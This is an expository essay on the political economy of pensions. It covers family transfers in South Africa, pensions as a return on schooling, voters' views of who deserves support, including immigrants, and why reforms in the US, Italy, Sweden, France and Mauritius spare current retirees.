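More than a quarter of black South African children under five lived with a pensioner in 1993. In *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, Duflo (2003) tested whether these children benefited by comparing households where a woman had just reached pension age with households where a woman had almost reached it. She found that a woman's pension raised girls' weight for their height by 1.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely children normally differ) but had no significant effect on boys.

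Poorer children were more likely to live with a pensioner, so Duflo also compared younger children with older ones. A five-year-old's height still reflects years of poor nutrition before the pensions rose, while a one-year-old has lived with the larger pension for most of its life. The younger children had caught up more, as expected if pensions improve nutrition. The estimated gain in girls' height for their age was 1.16 standard deviations, nearly as large as the gap of 1.38 between children living with a woman of pension age and well-nourished American children.

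Duflo found no similar benefit from men's pensions, but her estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. For girls' weight, the estimate for a man's pension is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.74, which is compatible with a large loss or with a gain as big as the one from a woman's pension.

Comparing households is also a problem because a pension can change who lives in them. In *Pension Income and the Well-being of Children and Grandchildren*, Hamoudi and Thomas (2005) found that people old enough for a pension tended to live with shorter and less educated adults. A pension can't change an adult's height, so these adults must have been more likely to move in or stay. If families also choose which children live with a pensioner, Duflo's estimates could be too high or too low. Hamoudi and Thomas also found that households spent more on girls' goods and health care when a man received the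 pension, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only grandmothers help.

*The effect of old age pensions on child deprivation* found some evidence that women favored girls and men favored boys. But the effect on children's weight for height depended on the choice of statistical model. South African pensions probably reached many grandchildren, though it is much less certain that they improved girls' health as much as Duflo estimated.

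Pensions also seem to have helped some adult children find work. *Labor supply responses to large social transfers* (2009), which followed households over time, found that working-age relatives were more likely to have a job after a pension arrived, and much more likely to leave home for work. The pension could support them until they earned enough to live on, and the pensioner could look after their small children. Jensen had found no significant change in migration or work. An earlier study found that working-age men in pensioners' households worked less, but Hamoudi and Thomas point out that people with poor job prospects may have moved in with pensioners.

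In richer countries, old people give their families more than they get. Albertini, Kohli and Vogel studied people aged 50 and over in ten European countries and reported in 2007 that parents gave their children money and help much more often than children gave them to parents. Gifts were less common in southern Europe than in the Nordic countries, but larger. National Transfer Accounts, an international project that estimates what people of each age give and receive through governments and families, show a similar pattern for the United States and much of Europe. But in several East Asian countries, families have on balance given money to the old. These findings don't show how much less European parents would give if their pensions were smaller.

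### Pensions as a return on schooling

Parents can't make a child sign a contract to repay them for an education, so they may spend too little on it, especially if they are poor and need the money for their own old age. In *Good Samaritans, Rotten Parent Theorem, Old Age, and Investment in Human Capital* (2011), Becker, Murphy and Spenkuch suggest that parents try to get around this by raising children who will want to help them later.

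In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that governments solve the same problem by taxing working adults to pay for schools, then taxing the educated children to pay those adults' pensions. Both generations can gain if schooling raises the children's earnings by more than the pensions cost them. Becker and Murphy see the pension as repayment for what the old have already spent on schools, whereas in Rangel's bargain voters fund schools because they would otherwise lose their pensions.

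In *Social Security in Theory and Practice (II)*, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999) turned this idea into a formula. If a generation spends S on the next generation's schooling and later receives D in pensions, its return over the whole period is ln(D/S). Suppose 100 workers each earn 1 and spend a tenth of it on schools, so S is 10. Thirty years later, 100 workers each earn 2 and pay 15 percent of it for pensions, so D is 30. The annual return is ln(3)/30, or about 3.7 percent. If low birth rates leave only 50 workers, D is 15 and the annual return falls to 1.4 percent.

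Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin doubt that the theory explains real pensions. If the return at least matches that on other investments, every generation gains, which conflicts with estimates that governments have redistributed heavily from young to old. If the return is worse, the government must force workers to take part, and the theory no longer explains why it does so. They also note that companies pay dividends to shareholders whether or not they work, while many pension systems have penalized old people for working.

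Later American figures seem to weaken their first objection. In *Who Wins and Who Loses?*, Bommier, Lee and colleagues (2004) calculated what Americans born between 1850 and 2090 would receive in public education, pensions and health care, minus the taxes they would pay for them. Every generation born from 1950 to 2050 had a net gain, while many people already old in 2004 had a net loss. The generations that first paid for public schools had lost heavily, and the early windfalls from Social Security and Medicare, the health program for the old, made up for part of that loss.

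Bommier and colleagues consider this roughly consistent with Becker and Murphy's theory. But the estimated gains for people born recently depend on forecasts, and such a balance could arise even if no voter thought of pensions as repayment for schooling.

### What if families vote together?

In *A Static Model for Voting on Social Security*, Bohn (2009) models relatives who vote for whatever leaves their family as a whole better off. These voters ignore any pension they might one day draw themselves, so they don't need to trust the next generation to pay for it.

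Suppose 30 percent of voters are retired and 70 percent work. If each worker pays 3, each retiree receives 7. The table shows what different families gain.

| Family | Pays | Receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retiree, no workers | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| One retiree, one worker | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| One retiree, two workers | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| One retiree, three workers | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| One worker, no retirees | 3 | 0 | −3 |

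A family gains from pensions if retirees make up a larger share of its voters than of all voters. In a country of 100 voters, 30 retirees need the votes of more than 20 workers for a majority. Relatives can supply those votes if more than two-thirds of the retirees have one working relative each, or if more than a third have two each. Families with three workers per retiree would do better to support their retiree privately, so pensions can fail in a country of very large families.

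Bohn thinks most families in rich countries are small enough to gain from pensions. If retirees are just under 20 percent of voters, as they were in the United States when he wrote, even a family with one retiree and four workers gains. Smaller families also gain more from each increase in contributions, and Bohn suggests that pensions may have grown partly because families shrank.

Even when a family gains from the pension, its worker may lose money. In the family with one retiree and one worker, the worker pays 3. If the pension displaced as much help as in South Africa, the worker would save only 1.75 to 2.10 by giving the parent less. For the worker to break even, the parent would have to make up the rest with gifts, child care or an inheritance. Bohn's model assumes that relatives can make such deals. He gives the example of a student who votes against pension cuts because the cuts might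 force the student's parents to send money to the grandparents instead.

This is the weakest part of the theory. Ballots are secret, so a mother can't check how her son voted before deciding what to leave him. Relatives who care about one another may not need to check, but then affection explains much of the result. Bohn shows that families could produce a majority for pensions, but uses invented distributions of family ties rather than data on real families or votes.

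### People without children or parents

A childless retiree usually gets the same pension as a parent with the same contribution record, though some countries give parents extra credit for years spent raising children. Germany has charged childless workers more for long-term care insurance since 2005, but not for pensions. If pensions lasted only because families wanted them, we might expect governments to treat childless retirees worse.

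In Bohn's model, retirees with no family ties want the highest pensions, but they are too few to win a vote. They need the votes of other retirees' relatives to form a majority, and they benefit because the law pays everyone by the same rules. Becker and Murphy's theory can also justify paying them, since they paid taxes to school other people's children. But they avoided the private cost of raising children, and *Taxing reproduction*, a study of European countries, treats raising children as work that benefits people well beyond the family.

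Family ties may also affect whether old people support public spending on the young. The political scientists Achim Goerres and Markus Tepe argue that those with children or grandchildren are more willing to support it, either out of affection or because it helps their families.

That willingness seems to have limits. Busemeyer and Lober (2020), in *Between Solidarity and Self-Interest*, asked people in eight western European countries about education spending, and randomly varied whether the question mentioned a cost such as higher taxes or public debt. Older people's support dropped significantly when the question said that more money for education would mean lower pensions. Older people who trusted others were more supportive than those who didn't. Busemeyer and Lober lacked the detailed family data to test whether having grandchildren made a difference.

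It is also hard to tell whether workers whose parents have died care less about pensions than those with a living parent, because they tend to be older and closer to a pension of their own. Bohn's figures imply that an American born to 25-year-old parents has about a 60 percent chance of still having a living parent at age 60, so the two groups overlap enough in age to compare people of the same age.

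Existing polls offer only limited evidence. In the Cato Institute's survey, Americans aged 55 to 64 were far more willing than those aged 30 to 44 to protect current retirees at younger workers' expense. Many people lose their parents between those two age ranges. Relief from having to support their parents may lead some younger workers to favor pensions, but it can't explain why support for pensions keeps rising with age, as fewer people have living parents.

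## Why are the old thought to deserve support, and outsiders less so?

Many people seem willing to pay pensions to millions of old people they have never met because they think old people in general deserve help. Affection for a parent can't explain this support for strangers. These people are less sure that the unemployed deserve help and least sure about immigrants, even though many immigrants pay the same contributions as everyone else.

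### A ranking that most of Europe shares

*Immigrants, Welfare and Deservingness* (Van Oorschot, 2005) compared attitudes in 18 European countries using a survey from 1999 and 2000. Almost 24,000 people rated how concerned they were about the living conditions of four groups, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). In 13 countries, average concern was highest for the elderly, followed by sick and disabled people, the unemployed and immigrants. In the other five, the elderly tied for highest with sick and disabled people.

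Sixty-five percent of respondents were more concerned about the elderly than about immigrants, 29 percent were equally concerned about both, and 4 percent were more concerned about immigrants. The gap in concern averaged 1.1 points, ranging from 0.6 in Spain to 1.8 in Hungary.

Men and women, rich and poor, and people of different ages and religions gave almost the same ranking. Young people put the disabled slightly ahead of the elderly but otherwise kept the usual order. The elderly would therefore rank high even without their own answers.

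Concern is an imperfect measure of deservingness, the public's judgment of how far a group merits help. People might worry about pensioners because pensions are low. Van Oorschot replies that European governments protect the old and the sick better than the unemployed and immigrants, so if people worried most about the least protected groups, the ranking would be reversed. The survey is also old, but Harell, Banting and Kymlicka report in *Inclusive Redistribution and Perceptions of Membership* (2025) that more recent studies still find immigrants at the bottom across Europe and beyond.

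### Five criteria

From earlier research, Van Oorschot drew five criteria that people use to judge who deserves help. Sociologists now call them CARIN, after their initials.

| Criterion | Who seems more deserving | Why pensioners do well |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People who are not to blame for their situation | Nobody can help growing old |
| Attitude | People who are likeable, grateful and willing to conform | The old don't have a reputation for being demanding |
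| Reciprocity | People who have contributed or may do so later | Most pensioners worked for decades |
| Identity | People who seem close to "us" | They are our parents and grandparents, and we expect to be old too |
| Need | People who need more help | Age brings illness and makes it harder to earn |

Van Oorschot expected immigrants to do especially badly on identity and reciprocity. Natives may also blame them for needing help, since most chose to move. Unemployed people fall in between. They usually belong to the national community and have often paid into an insurance scheme, but others may suspect them of not wanting a job.

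Need is probably the pensioners' weakest claim today, at least in Britain, where they are now less likely than other people to be poor.

Children are no more to blame for their situation than pensioners are, and they can't earn a living either. But YouGov found much less support in Britain for a triple lock on children's benefits than for the one on pensions, and 55 percent of people over 65 opposed the one for children. Reciprocity may be part of the reason, because children have not yet worked or paid taxes. However, children's benefits are paid to their parents, whom voters may blame for having a family they can't afford. People may also be more willing to keep an existing guarantee than to create a new one.

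### Having paid, having worked and being old

It is hard to tell whether people support typical pensioners for their age, their work or their contributions, because such pensioners have all three. Three imaginary 70-year-olds can differ in work and contributions: an employee who paid contributions for 40 years, a carer who spent the same years raising children and nursing a parent without pay, and an heir who lived on family money. A strictly contributory scheme pays only the employee, while a scheme that gives credit for years of care also pays the carer.

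New Zealand pays all three without requiring contributions, as long as they have lived there for ten years, a minimum that is rising in stages to 20. So even a country that pays people for being old requires some evidence that they belong.

*A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions* reports an experiment that separated contributions from age, though it dealt with unemployment benefits. Americans and Germans said how large a benefit they would give to imaginary claimants who had paid taxes and contributions for different lengths of time. Respondents in both countries thought claimants who had paid for eight years deserved significantly more than those who had paid for one. Four years made a significant difference only in the United States, and two years made no significant difference in either country. People seem to reward contributions, but mainly when claimants have paid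 for a fairly long time.

Resigning from a job or making no effort to find a new one reduced the benefit by about ten percentage points. These factors would matter less for pensions, because few people expect a 75-year-old to look for work.

In the Cato Institute's American poll, 86 percent said Social Security should go to everyone who had paid in, while 14 percent would pay only old people in financial need. These figures may overstate support for rewarding contributions, because the question didn't offer the option of paying all old people. When Cato asked about paying all retirees the same $1,800 a month to deal with the program's shortfall, 48 percent were in favor, even though this would break the link between contributions and benefits.

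Support for the flat pension fell from 61 percent among people earning under $30,000 to 32 percent among those earning over $150,000. Some high earners may sincerely believe that larger contributions should bring a larger pension, but they would also lose the most money from a switch to a flat one.

Many Americans will put need ahead of contributions. Sixty-one percent supported reducing high earners' benefits to protect low earners' benefits. Support was 41 percent when the wording of another question included high earners' larger contributions. Cato presents this as a large drop, but the second question also had a "not sure" option, which 30 percent chose. Among those who took a side, 59 percent were in favor, almost the same as before.

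### Would the belief survive the facts?

Sixty percent of Americans see Social Security as a retirement savings program they paid for, and only 24 percent see it as welfare. Roosevelt hoped payroll contributions would create this belief that pensions are earned. It has persisted even though the Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that contributions give workers no property right to a pension.

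The belief that the old deserve support could take two forms. A retiree might say "I saved this money," which is mistaken because the government spent most of it on earlier retirees. Another might say "I supported the generation before me, so the next one should support me," which describes a pay-as-you-go pension quite accurately. Learning how the program works would undermine only the first claim.

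Older Americans' answers suggest that the belief doesn't depend on people imagining that they have a personal account. Only 19 percent of those over 65 think that the government saved or invested their taxes for them, compared with half of those under 30. Yet 14 percent of the older group call Social Security welfare, compared with 33 percent of the younger. Older people have also paid the taxes for longer, and most already draw the pension, which may explain part of the difference.

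A pension may be harder to defend as earned when it is worth more than the retiree paid. Fifty-five percent of Americans wrongly believe that the first recipients paid in at least as much as they got back. Fifty-nine percent would cut benefits that exceed what workers and their employers paid in. Taken literally, this would affect many retirees, because even ordinary returns over several decades make a pension worth much more than the contributions. Most respondents probably had larger windfalls in mind.

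People over 65 seem to think they have earned the pension the government promised them, whatever their contributions were worth. Fifty-nine percent of them would refuse a benefit cut even if they were guaranteed to get back everything they and their employers had paid in, plus reasonable interest.

### Generous, but only to "our own"

In 1990 the political scientists Jørgen Goul Andersen and Tor Bjørklund used the term welfare chauvinism for the view that welfare services should be restricted to "our own". They were studying people who voted for the Progress Parties of Denmark and Norway, which had begun as protests against high taxes and later campaigned against immigration.

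*Welfare Chauvinism in the Face of Ethnic Diversity* (van der Meer and Reeskens, 2021) describes welfare chauvinism as support for generous benefits combined with a wish to keep them mainly for one's own group. Someone who wants to cut everyone's pension is therefore not a welfare chauvinist, and neither is someone who wants generous pensions for everyone living in the country.

In 2008 and 2009 the European Social Survey asked when immigrants should get the same rights to benefits and services as citizens. Roughly four in ten people said immigrants should first work and pay taxes for at least a year, which was the most common answer. The next most common was that they should first become citizens. Fewer people would grant equal rights on arrival or after a year's residence regardless of work, and few said never. Most Europeans would therefore admit immigrants to the welfare state, but on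 conditions that native-born citizens don't have to meet.

Van der Meer and Reeskens point out that this question covers only half of welfare chauvinism, because it leaves out how generous the benefits should be. It also doesn't show whether people who demand a year of work from immigrants would treat them as equals afterward.

### Can a good record make up for being foreign?

To test this, Reeskens and van der Meer ran an experiment in the Netherlands in March 2014. They described one imaginary unemployed person to each of about 23,000 native Dutch people and asked how much unemployment benefit that person should get. They varied nine characteristics at random so that they could compare foreign and native claimants who were alike in other ways.

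Respondents gave the most weight to what claimants did to get back into work, then to whether they were to blame for losing their job, and then to whether they were of foreign origin. *The Inevitable Deservingness Gap* (2019) reports that even a blameless foreign claimant who was trying hard to find work got less support than a Dutch claimant in the same position.

This result is about effort rather than past contributions. The American and German experiment did vary years of contributions, and also found that claimants with an immigrant background seemed less deserving on average, though the penalty depended on where they came from. But this average doesn't show whether the penalty is smaller for immigrants who have contributed for many years.

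Harell and colleagues describe other studies with mixed results. In one, people considered the children of immigrants just as deserving as natives if they had worked steadily and were looking for a new job. In another, a work history reduced the gap but did not remove it.

Prejudice against other ethnic groups can't fully explain the penalty. TU Dresden's *Exploring the Migrant Deservingness Gap* (2025) summarizes research in which the political scientist Kris-Stella Trump compared migrants and native-born Americans of the same ethnicity. Americans still thought hard-working recent migrants deserved less than the native-born. But some respondents may have been applying the reciprocity criterion, since recent migrants have had little time to contribute.

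Harell, Banting and Kymlicka propose that natives also care whether immigrants are committed to the country. They surveyed 13,760 people in Canada, the United States and five European countries, and asked how immigrants compared with other residents on six points:

- identifying with the country
- caring about other people's needs
- making sacrifices for others
- contributing a fair share by working and paying taxes
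- taking pride in their nationality
- volunteering to fight in a war

In the United States, 43 percent of native-born respondents rated immigrants as less committed than other people, as did 49 percent in Canada, almost 60 percent in Britain, and 72 to 76 percent in Denmark, France, Italy and Sweden. Respondents who thought immigrants were as committed as other people were much more willing to include them in social programs than those who gave immigrants the lowest rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference ranged from 0.15 in Italy to 0.23 in Britain, after accounting for dislike of immigrants, political ideology and general support for redistribution.

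The survey can't show that changing people's view of immigrants' commitment would change their view of immigrants' benefits, because someone who wants to exclude immigrants may call them disloyal to justify it. But the answers to the six questions suggest why a work record might not be enough to win support. A native who thinks an immigrant works and pays taxes may still doubt that the immigrant would make sacrifices for the country.

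It is also unclear whether living among immigrants makes people more willing to include them. In Van Oorschot's data, the gap in concern between the elderly and immigrants tended to be smaller in countries with more foreign-born residents. Van der Meer and Reeskens found the opposite across Dutch neighborhoods. People in diverse neighborhoods were less willing to support unemployed migrants but just as willing to support unemployed natives. The Dutch study has far more data points than the 18 in the country comparison, but people choose where to live, so diversity may not have caused the difference.

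If diversity mainly makes people want to exclude newcomers, pensions for native-born retirees could remain popular as immigration rises. Harell and colleagues cite a review of 464 articles, which found that research is almost evenly split on whether diversity weakens support for the welfare state as a whole.

### Farm and domestic workers in 1935

The American pension law of 1935 covered only about half of the country's jobs. The jobs it left out included farm and domestic work, which employed 65 percent of black workers and 27 percent of white ones. Many historians, including Linda Gordon, have argued that Southern Democrats in Congress wanted to keep black workers dependent on low-paid jobs.

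DeWitt (2010) disputes this in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers*. The bill that Roosevelt sent to Congress included both groups. Henry Morgenthau, his treasury secretary, then asked a House committee to leave them out because the government would struggle to collect small sums from scattered farms and households. The committee agreed almost without dissent, and only four of its 18 members came from the South.

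DeWitt also argues that historians have confused two parts of the law. Edwin Witte, who directed the work on Roosevelt's plan, wrote that some Southern senators feared federal interference in how their states treated black people. But Witte was describing the debate over means-tested aid to the old, which the states would run. The contributory pension was a purely federal program.

Critics of this explanation point out that Britain already collected contributions from such workers through stamps that employers bought and stuck in a book. Roosevelt's planners had studied this system and thought it complicated and open to fraud. *Left Out*, an article on American unemployment insurance, adds that schemes in other countries often excluded farm and domestic workers too, and that American experts probably copied them.

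DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, makes a strong case that Southern congressmen didn't come up with the exclusion. He is less able to show why they accepted it. The vote was nearly unanimous and followed little debate, so it leaves few clues to their motives. The Treasury wanted the change for practical reasons, but a congressman could still have welcomed it for racial ones. DeWitt notes that 74 percent of the excluded farm and domestic workers were white, but this doesn't settle the matter, since black workers were still more than twice as likely as white workers to be in an excluded job.

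Whatever the motive, the exclusion fell most heavily on minorities, as Stoesz (2016) stresses in *The excluded*. Congress brought most of the excluded workers into the program in 1950 and the rest in 1954. A maid who was 50 when the original law passed was 65 when Congress covered her occupation. She had worked as long as a factory worker her age but had not been allowed to build up a contribution record.

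DeWitt points out that many workers and employers in the 1930s would have been glad to avoid the tax. Even after 1950, some domestic workers asked their employers to pay them in cash and not report it. This made sense for people who needed every dollar, but it weakened their later claim to a pension.

### Immigrants' benefits in 1996 and 2025

In August 1996 Congress barred most noncitizen immigrants from Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested program for people who are old, blind or disabled. The law exempted some groups, including refugees for their first few years and legal permanent residents who had worked for ten years. It also applied to immigrants already receiving the money, but Congress restored payments to most of them a year later.

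The 1996 law let legal immigrants keep their contributory pensions. A 70-year-old permanent resident with a short work record could lose means-tested aid, while a richer neighbor from the same country kept a Social Security pension after working for ten years. If need were the only test, the poorer resident would have had the stronger claim. Congress treated contributions as a substitute for citizenship, and also let immigrants with the same ten-year record qualify for the means-tested program.

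The same law barred immigrants from drawing Social Security while they lived in the United States illegally, even if they had paid the payroll tax. In 2013 the program's actuaries estimated that in 2010 unauthorized workers and their employers had paid in about $12 billion more than such workers received.

In July 2025 Congress went further with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that limits Medicare to citizens, permanent residents and a few other groups. Refugees and people granted asylum no longer qualify unless they become permanent residents, even if they have paid Medicare tax for the usual ten years. Those already enrolled are due to lose coverage in January 2027.

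Congress has now taken Medicare away from some immigrants who entered the program legally and paid what it required. In 1996, it mostly restricted programs that immigrants had not paid into directly. Medicare is health insurance rather than a pension, though, and many refugees can qualify again by becoming permanent residents.

### Immigrants who do receive pensions

Millions of immigrants receive contributory pensions, which suggests that people do not judge every claim by identity. Permanent residents of the United States qualify for Social Security after the same ten years of work as citizens. Harell and colleagues report that Western democracies exclude immigrants from social benefits less than they did in the 1980s, although many have tightened access to means-tested aid.

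European Union law lets people combine their years of work in different member countries. Spain normally requires 15 years of contributions for a pension. A Polish worker with ten years in Spain and 25 in Poland can count all 35, and Spain pays ten thirty-fifths of the pension it would owe for 35 years of work there. The worker can collect it after moving back to Poland.

These pensions can coexist with public doubts about immigrants because officials decide each claim by looking up the claimant's age and contributions, not by asking voters who deserves help. In the Dutch experiment, respondents knew that the claimant was foreign, and they could set the benefit as low as they liked. To exclude immigrants from these pensions, a parliament would have to write a separate rule for people who had paid the same tax as everyone else.

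Opinion surveys also tend to ask about "immigrants" in general, which may bring to mind a young man who has just arrived. Van Oorschot didn't ask about a 75-year-old immigrant who had worked in the country for 40 years, whom people might see mainly as old or mainly as foreign.

By the time immigrants draw a pension, most have ties to the country beyond their contributions. They may have become citizens and voters, and their children may have gone to school with natives' children. So the fact that they receive pensions doesn't prove that contributions alone were enough.

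People who contribute without gaining these ties provide a better test. Unauthorized workers in the United States pay contributions but generally get nothing back, though many voters would say this is because they broke the law. The Polish worker who goes home gets a Spanish pension without being a Spanish citizen or resident. But Spain also gains from the arrangement, because Poland and the other member countries must do the same for Spaniards who have worked there.

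## Why do pension reforms spare people who have already retired?

Rich countries have cut pensions many times since the 1980s, but they usually exempted current retirees, and often people close to retirement, so most of the cuts fell on younger workers. Retirees have little chance to make up a loss, and they have lobbies to defend them. They also notice a cut at once, while a young worker may not learn of one for years. Governments do still take money from current retirees, mostly in small amounts, through taxes and smaller yearly pension increases.

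Grandfathering may also explain why reform has been easier than theory suggests. *The political economy of pensions* (Stenbäck 2012), a survey of economic models, found that prospects for reform looked poor in the models but better in recent evidence. In many of these models, everyone votes on a single contribution rate, but a real government can cut pensions for some birth years and not others.

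### Why retirees are hard to cut

Retirees can't go back and save more. Suppose a government lowers pensions by $200 a month, or $48,000 over a 20-year retirement. Ignoring interest, a worker 25 years from retirement can replace the money by saving $160 a month, while one with five years left has to save $800 a month. A 75-year-old usually has no wages to save from. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, by the officials who oversee US Social Security, advises Congress to phase in changes for this reason. This argument supports giving people notice, but it doesn't explain why governments also exempt retirees with plenty of savings.

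Losses that arrive immediately are also dangerous for politicians. In May 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that people who retired at 62 should get 55 percent of a full pension instead of 80 percent, starting the following January. Some 61-year-olds would have lost almost a third of their expected pension with less than eight months' notice. The Senate voted 96 to 0 against penalizing early retirees this way. Two years later Congress agreed to cut the pension for people retiring at 62 to 70 percent of a full pension, but the cut began in 2000 and took full effect only in 2022. This cut was less than half as large as Reagan's, so the delay was only part of what made it acceptable.

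The political scientist Paul Pierson used the term policy feedback for the way an existing program changes later politics. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), he compared Reagan's record with that of Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister. Britain's earnings-related pension, SERPS, had started only in 1978, so few people had built up much of it when Thatcher's government cut it in 1986. Social Security was four decades older, tens of millions of Americans were living on it, and lobbies such as AARP had grown up around it. The comparison is imperfect because a British prime minister with a majority can pass almost any law, while an American president needs the agreement of Congress.

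People who will lose decades from now have no such lobby, and often don't know they will lose. The British law of 1986 also halved the SERPS pension that widows and widowers could inherit from 2000 onward. For years official leaflets failed to mention this, and hardly anyone protested. Once the mistake became widely known, ministers postponed the change to 2002, exempted people who had reached pension age by then, and phased it in over eight years for everyone else.

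### Paying twice

Grandfathering makes it expensive to replace a pay-as-you-go pension with a funded one. If workers' contributions go into their own savings, the government needs other money to pay people who have already retired. That money usually comes from the same workers, who then pay for both their own pensions and those of current retirees. Economists call this the double payment problem.

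The earlier example with three equal groups shows how large the extra cost can be. Young and middle-aged workers each pay 1 per 20-year stage, retirees get 2, and savings earn 2 percent a year. A worker saving for the same pension would need to put aside only 0.54 per stage, so a funded pension looks much cheaper. If the government closes the old scheme but honors what people have earned in it, retirees keep their full pension, and the middle-aged, who have paid for half a career, will get half of one.

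| | Tax for old pensions | Own saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First 20 years, young worker | 1 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| First 20 years, middle-aged worker | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Next 20 years, any worker | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| After 40 years, any worker | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

With both stages of work counted and later payments valued in today's money, the young lose 0.57 from the reform and the middle-aged lose 0.67. Retirees gain nothing, and the first people to benefit are still children, so no voter has a selfish reason to support the reform.

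The reform also does not create wealth by itself. At 2 percent interest, the gains of all later generations are worth 1.24 today, exactly what current workers lose. The government could borrow to protect current workers, but later workers would have to pay interest on the debt. A funded system can still make a country richer if it leads people to save more or discourages work less, as its supporters usually argue it would.

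In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed letting younger workers move up to 4 percent of their wages from Social Security into personal accounts. He promised no changes for anyone aged 55 or over. The government would have had to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars in the first decade to keep paying retirees. Neither chamber of Congress voted on the plan.

### Four reforms compared

Governments have had more success with changes inside pay-as-you-go schemes.

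| Reform | Who kept the old rules | When the change began | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1983 | People born before 1938, then about 45 or older | 2000 | 2027, when people born in 1960 turn 67 |
| Italy, 1995 | Workers with at least 18 years of contributions | 1996 | Around 2040 |
| Sweden, 1994–1998 | People born before 1938 | 2001 | 2019, when people born in 1954 turned 65 |
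| France, 2023 | People born before September 1961 | September 2023 | 2032 as first passed, now 2033 |

The American changes of 1983 raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. Workers under 45 bore most of the cost. Someone born in 1960 who claims at 65 gets 13 percent less than under the old rules. But Social Security was within months of being unable to pay pensions on time, and a change that began in 2000 couldn't help with that. Congress therefore brought forward increases in the payroll tax and took a little from current retirees. It permanently delayed their yearly increase by six months, which costs them about 1.75 percent of a year's pension whenever prices rise by 3.5 percent. Better-off retirees also began paying income tax on up to half of their benefits.

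Italy's 1995 pension reform treated colleagues of almost the same age differently. A worker with at least 18 years of contributions by the end of that year kept the old formula, based on past earnings, for a whole career. Someone hired a few months too late to qualify kept it only for the years before 1996, and people who started work after that got none of it. Mass strikes had helped defeat a harsher plan in 1994, and the government then negotiated the 1995 law with the unions, which had many older members. During the debt crisis of 2011, Italy partly ended the exemption by applying the new formula to everyone's work from 2012 onward.

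Sweden phased in its new pension rules by birth year. People born in 1938 get a fifth of their pension under the new rules and four-fifths under the old. The new share rises by five percentage points a year until it reaches 100 percent for those born in 1954. Five parties with a large majority in parliament had agreed on the plan. Sweden also limited the double payment, in which workers pay for current retirees while saving for their own pensions. Of the 18.5 percent of earnings that goes toward a pension, 16 percentage points still pay current retirees and only 2.5 go into funded accounts. Younger workers took on most of the risk, since their pensions now depend on life expectancy and wage growth.

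France gave much less notice. Its law of April 2023 raised the minimum pension age from 62 to 64 in steps of three months per birth year, and required people born from 1965 onward to contribute for 43 years to get a full pension, according to CMS's *PLFSS pour 2026 : une lettre rectificative pour suspendre la réforme des retraites*. Vie publique's *Réforme des retraites 2023 projet de loi PLFSS rectificatif* (2023) gives September 1, 1961, as the first birth date affected. People born that day had expected to qualify in September 2023, and learned less than five months before then that they would have to wait until December.

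In December 2025 the French parliament suspended the increase in the pension age. The age stays at 62 years and 9 months until January 2028, which benefits people born between 1964 and 1968 (Dauvin, *Réforme et suspension de la réforme des retraites*, 2026). Most of them can retire three months earlier than under the 2023 law. The suspension delays the reform but doesn't abolish it, because the age of 64 will still apply, starting with people born in 1969 instead of 1968 (Service Public, *Suspension of pension reform*, 2026).

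A speaker in an Assemblée nationale committee said the suspension would cost 100 million euros in 2026 and 1.4 billion in 2027, before later concessions. The government had proposed to recover part of this by raising existing pensions by less than inflation, so current retirees would have helped pay for a concession to people about to retire.

Four cases are too few to show whether a couple of decades' notice or agreement between left and right does more to make a reform last. The American and Swedish reforms had support from both sides, while France's government forced its law through the lower house without a final vote.

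### Closer to retirement

Mauritius pays a basic pension that doesn't depend on contributions. In 2025 its government announced that the pension age would rise from 60 to 65, and quickly became unpopular. A revised plan in June 2026 restored access at 60 but added an income test. *Pension ou le deuxième acte d'un nouveau malaise !* (2026), a column in 5plus.mu, describes the revision as a correction that caused a new quarrel. The government said that almost eight in ten Mauritians would still get a full pension, and the opposition said that the middle class would pay.

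Under the new pension, which starts in January 2027, people can take a reduced amount at 60 or wait until 65 for the full one. Le Mauricien's *Budget* reports that the authorities expect nearly 90 percent of those eligible to claim at 60, and that only 31 percent of 61-year-olds are still working. Many people of that age would therefore have no wage to live on if the pension came later. Opposition continued after the retreat, with unions planning a day of civil disobedience for September 2026.

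The column in 5plus.mu asks whether a lifetime of taxes and contributions had been for nothing. People can evidently believe they have earned a pension even when the scheme isn't contributory.

France's proposed 2027 budget would have raised taxes for some people who had already retired. Retirees can deduct 10 percent of their pension from taxable income, up to 4,439 euros per household, and the government wanted to lower that limit to 3,000 euros. A household that pays tax at 30 percent and uses the whole deduction would lose about 36 euros a month. On October 15, 2026, the lower house rejected the change by 116 votes to 30, with only the president's allies in favor, according to LCP's *Budget 2027* (2026). The budget minister, David Amiel, argued that retirees were a quarter of the population and would bear only a tenth of the savings. Opponents from the far right to the Communists called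 the plan unfair to people on modest pensions, and a Socialist member said it would affect 4.6 million households.

That vote wasn't final. In November the Senate refused to abolish the deduction but capped it at 1,000 euros, as Public Sénat's *Budget 2027 : le Sénat renonce à supprimer l'abattement fiscal des retraités* (2026) reports, so senators voted to take more from better-off retirees than the government asked for.

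### Smaller yearly increases

Most governments raise pensions each year in line with prices or wages, which is called indexation. If a government skips an increase of 2 percent, a retiree with a pension of 1,500 euros a month will still see 1,500 euros on the bank statement, but the payment will be 30 euros lower than it would have been. Later increases build on the lower amount, so the loss lasts for life.

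Changing the index works more slowly and can save far more. In 1980 Thatcher's government linked Britain's basic pension to prices alone, instead of to earnings or prices, whichever grew faster. The pension kept its purchasing power but fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth by the late 2000s. If real wages grow by 1.5 percent a year, a pension linked only to prices loses 26 percent relative to wages over 20 years. This affects both current and future retirees. Britain restored the link to earnings with the triple lock in 2011.

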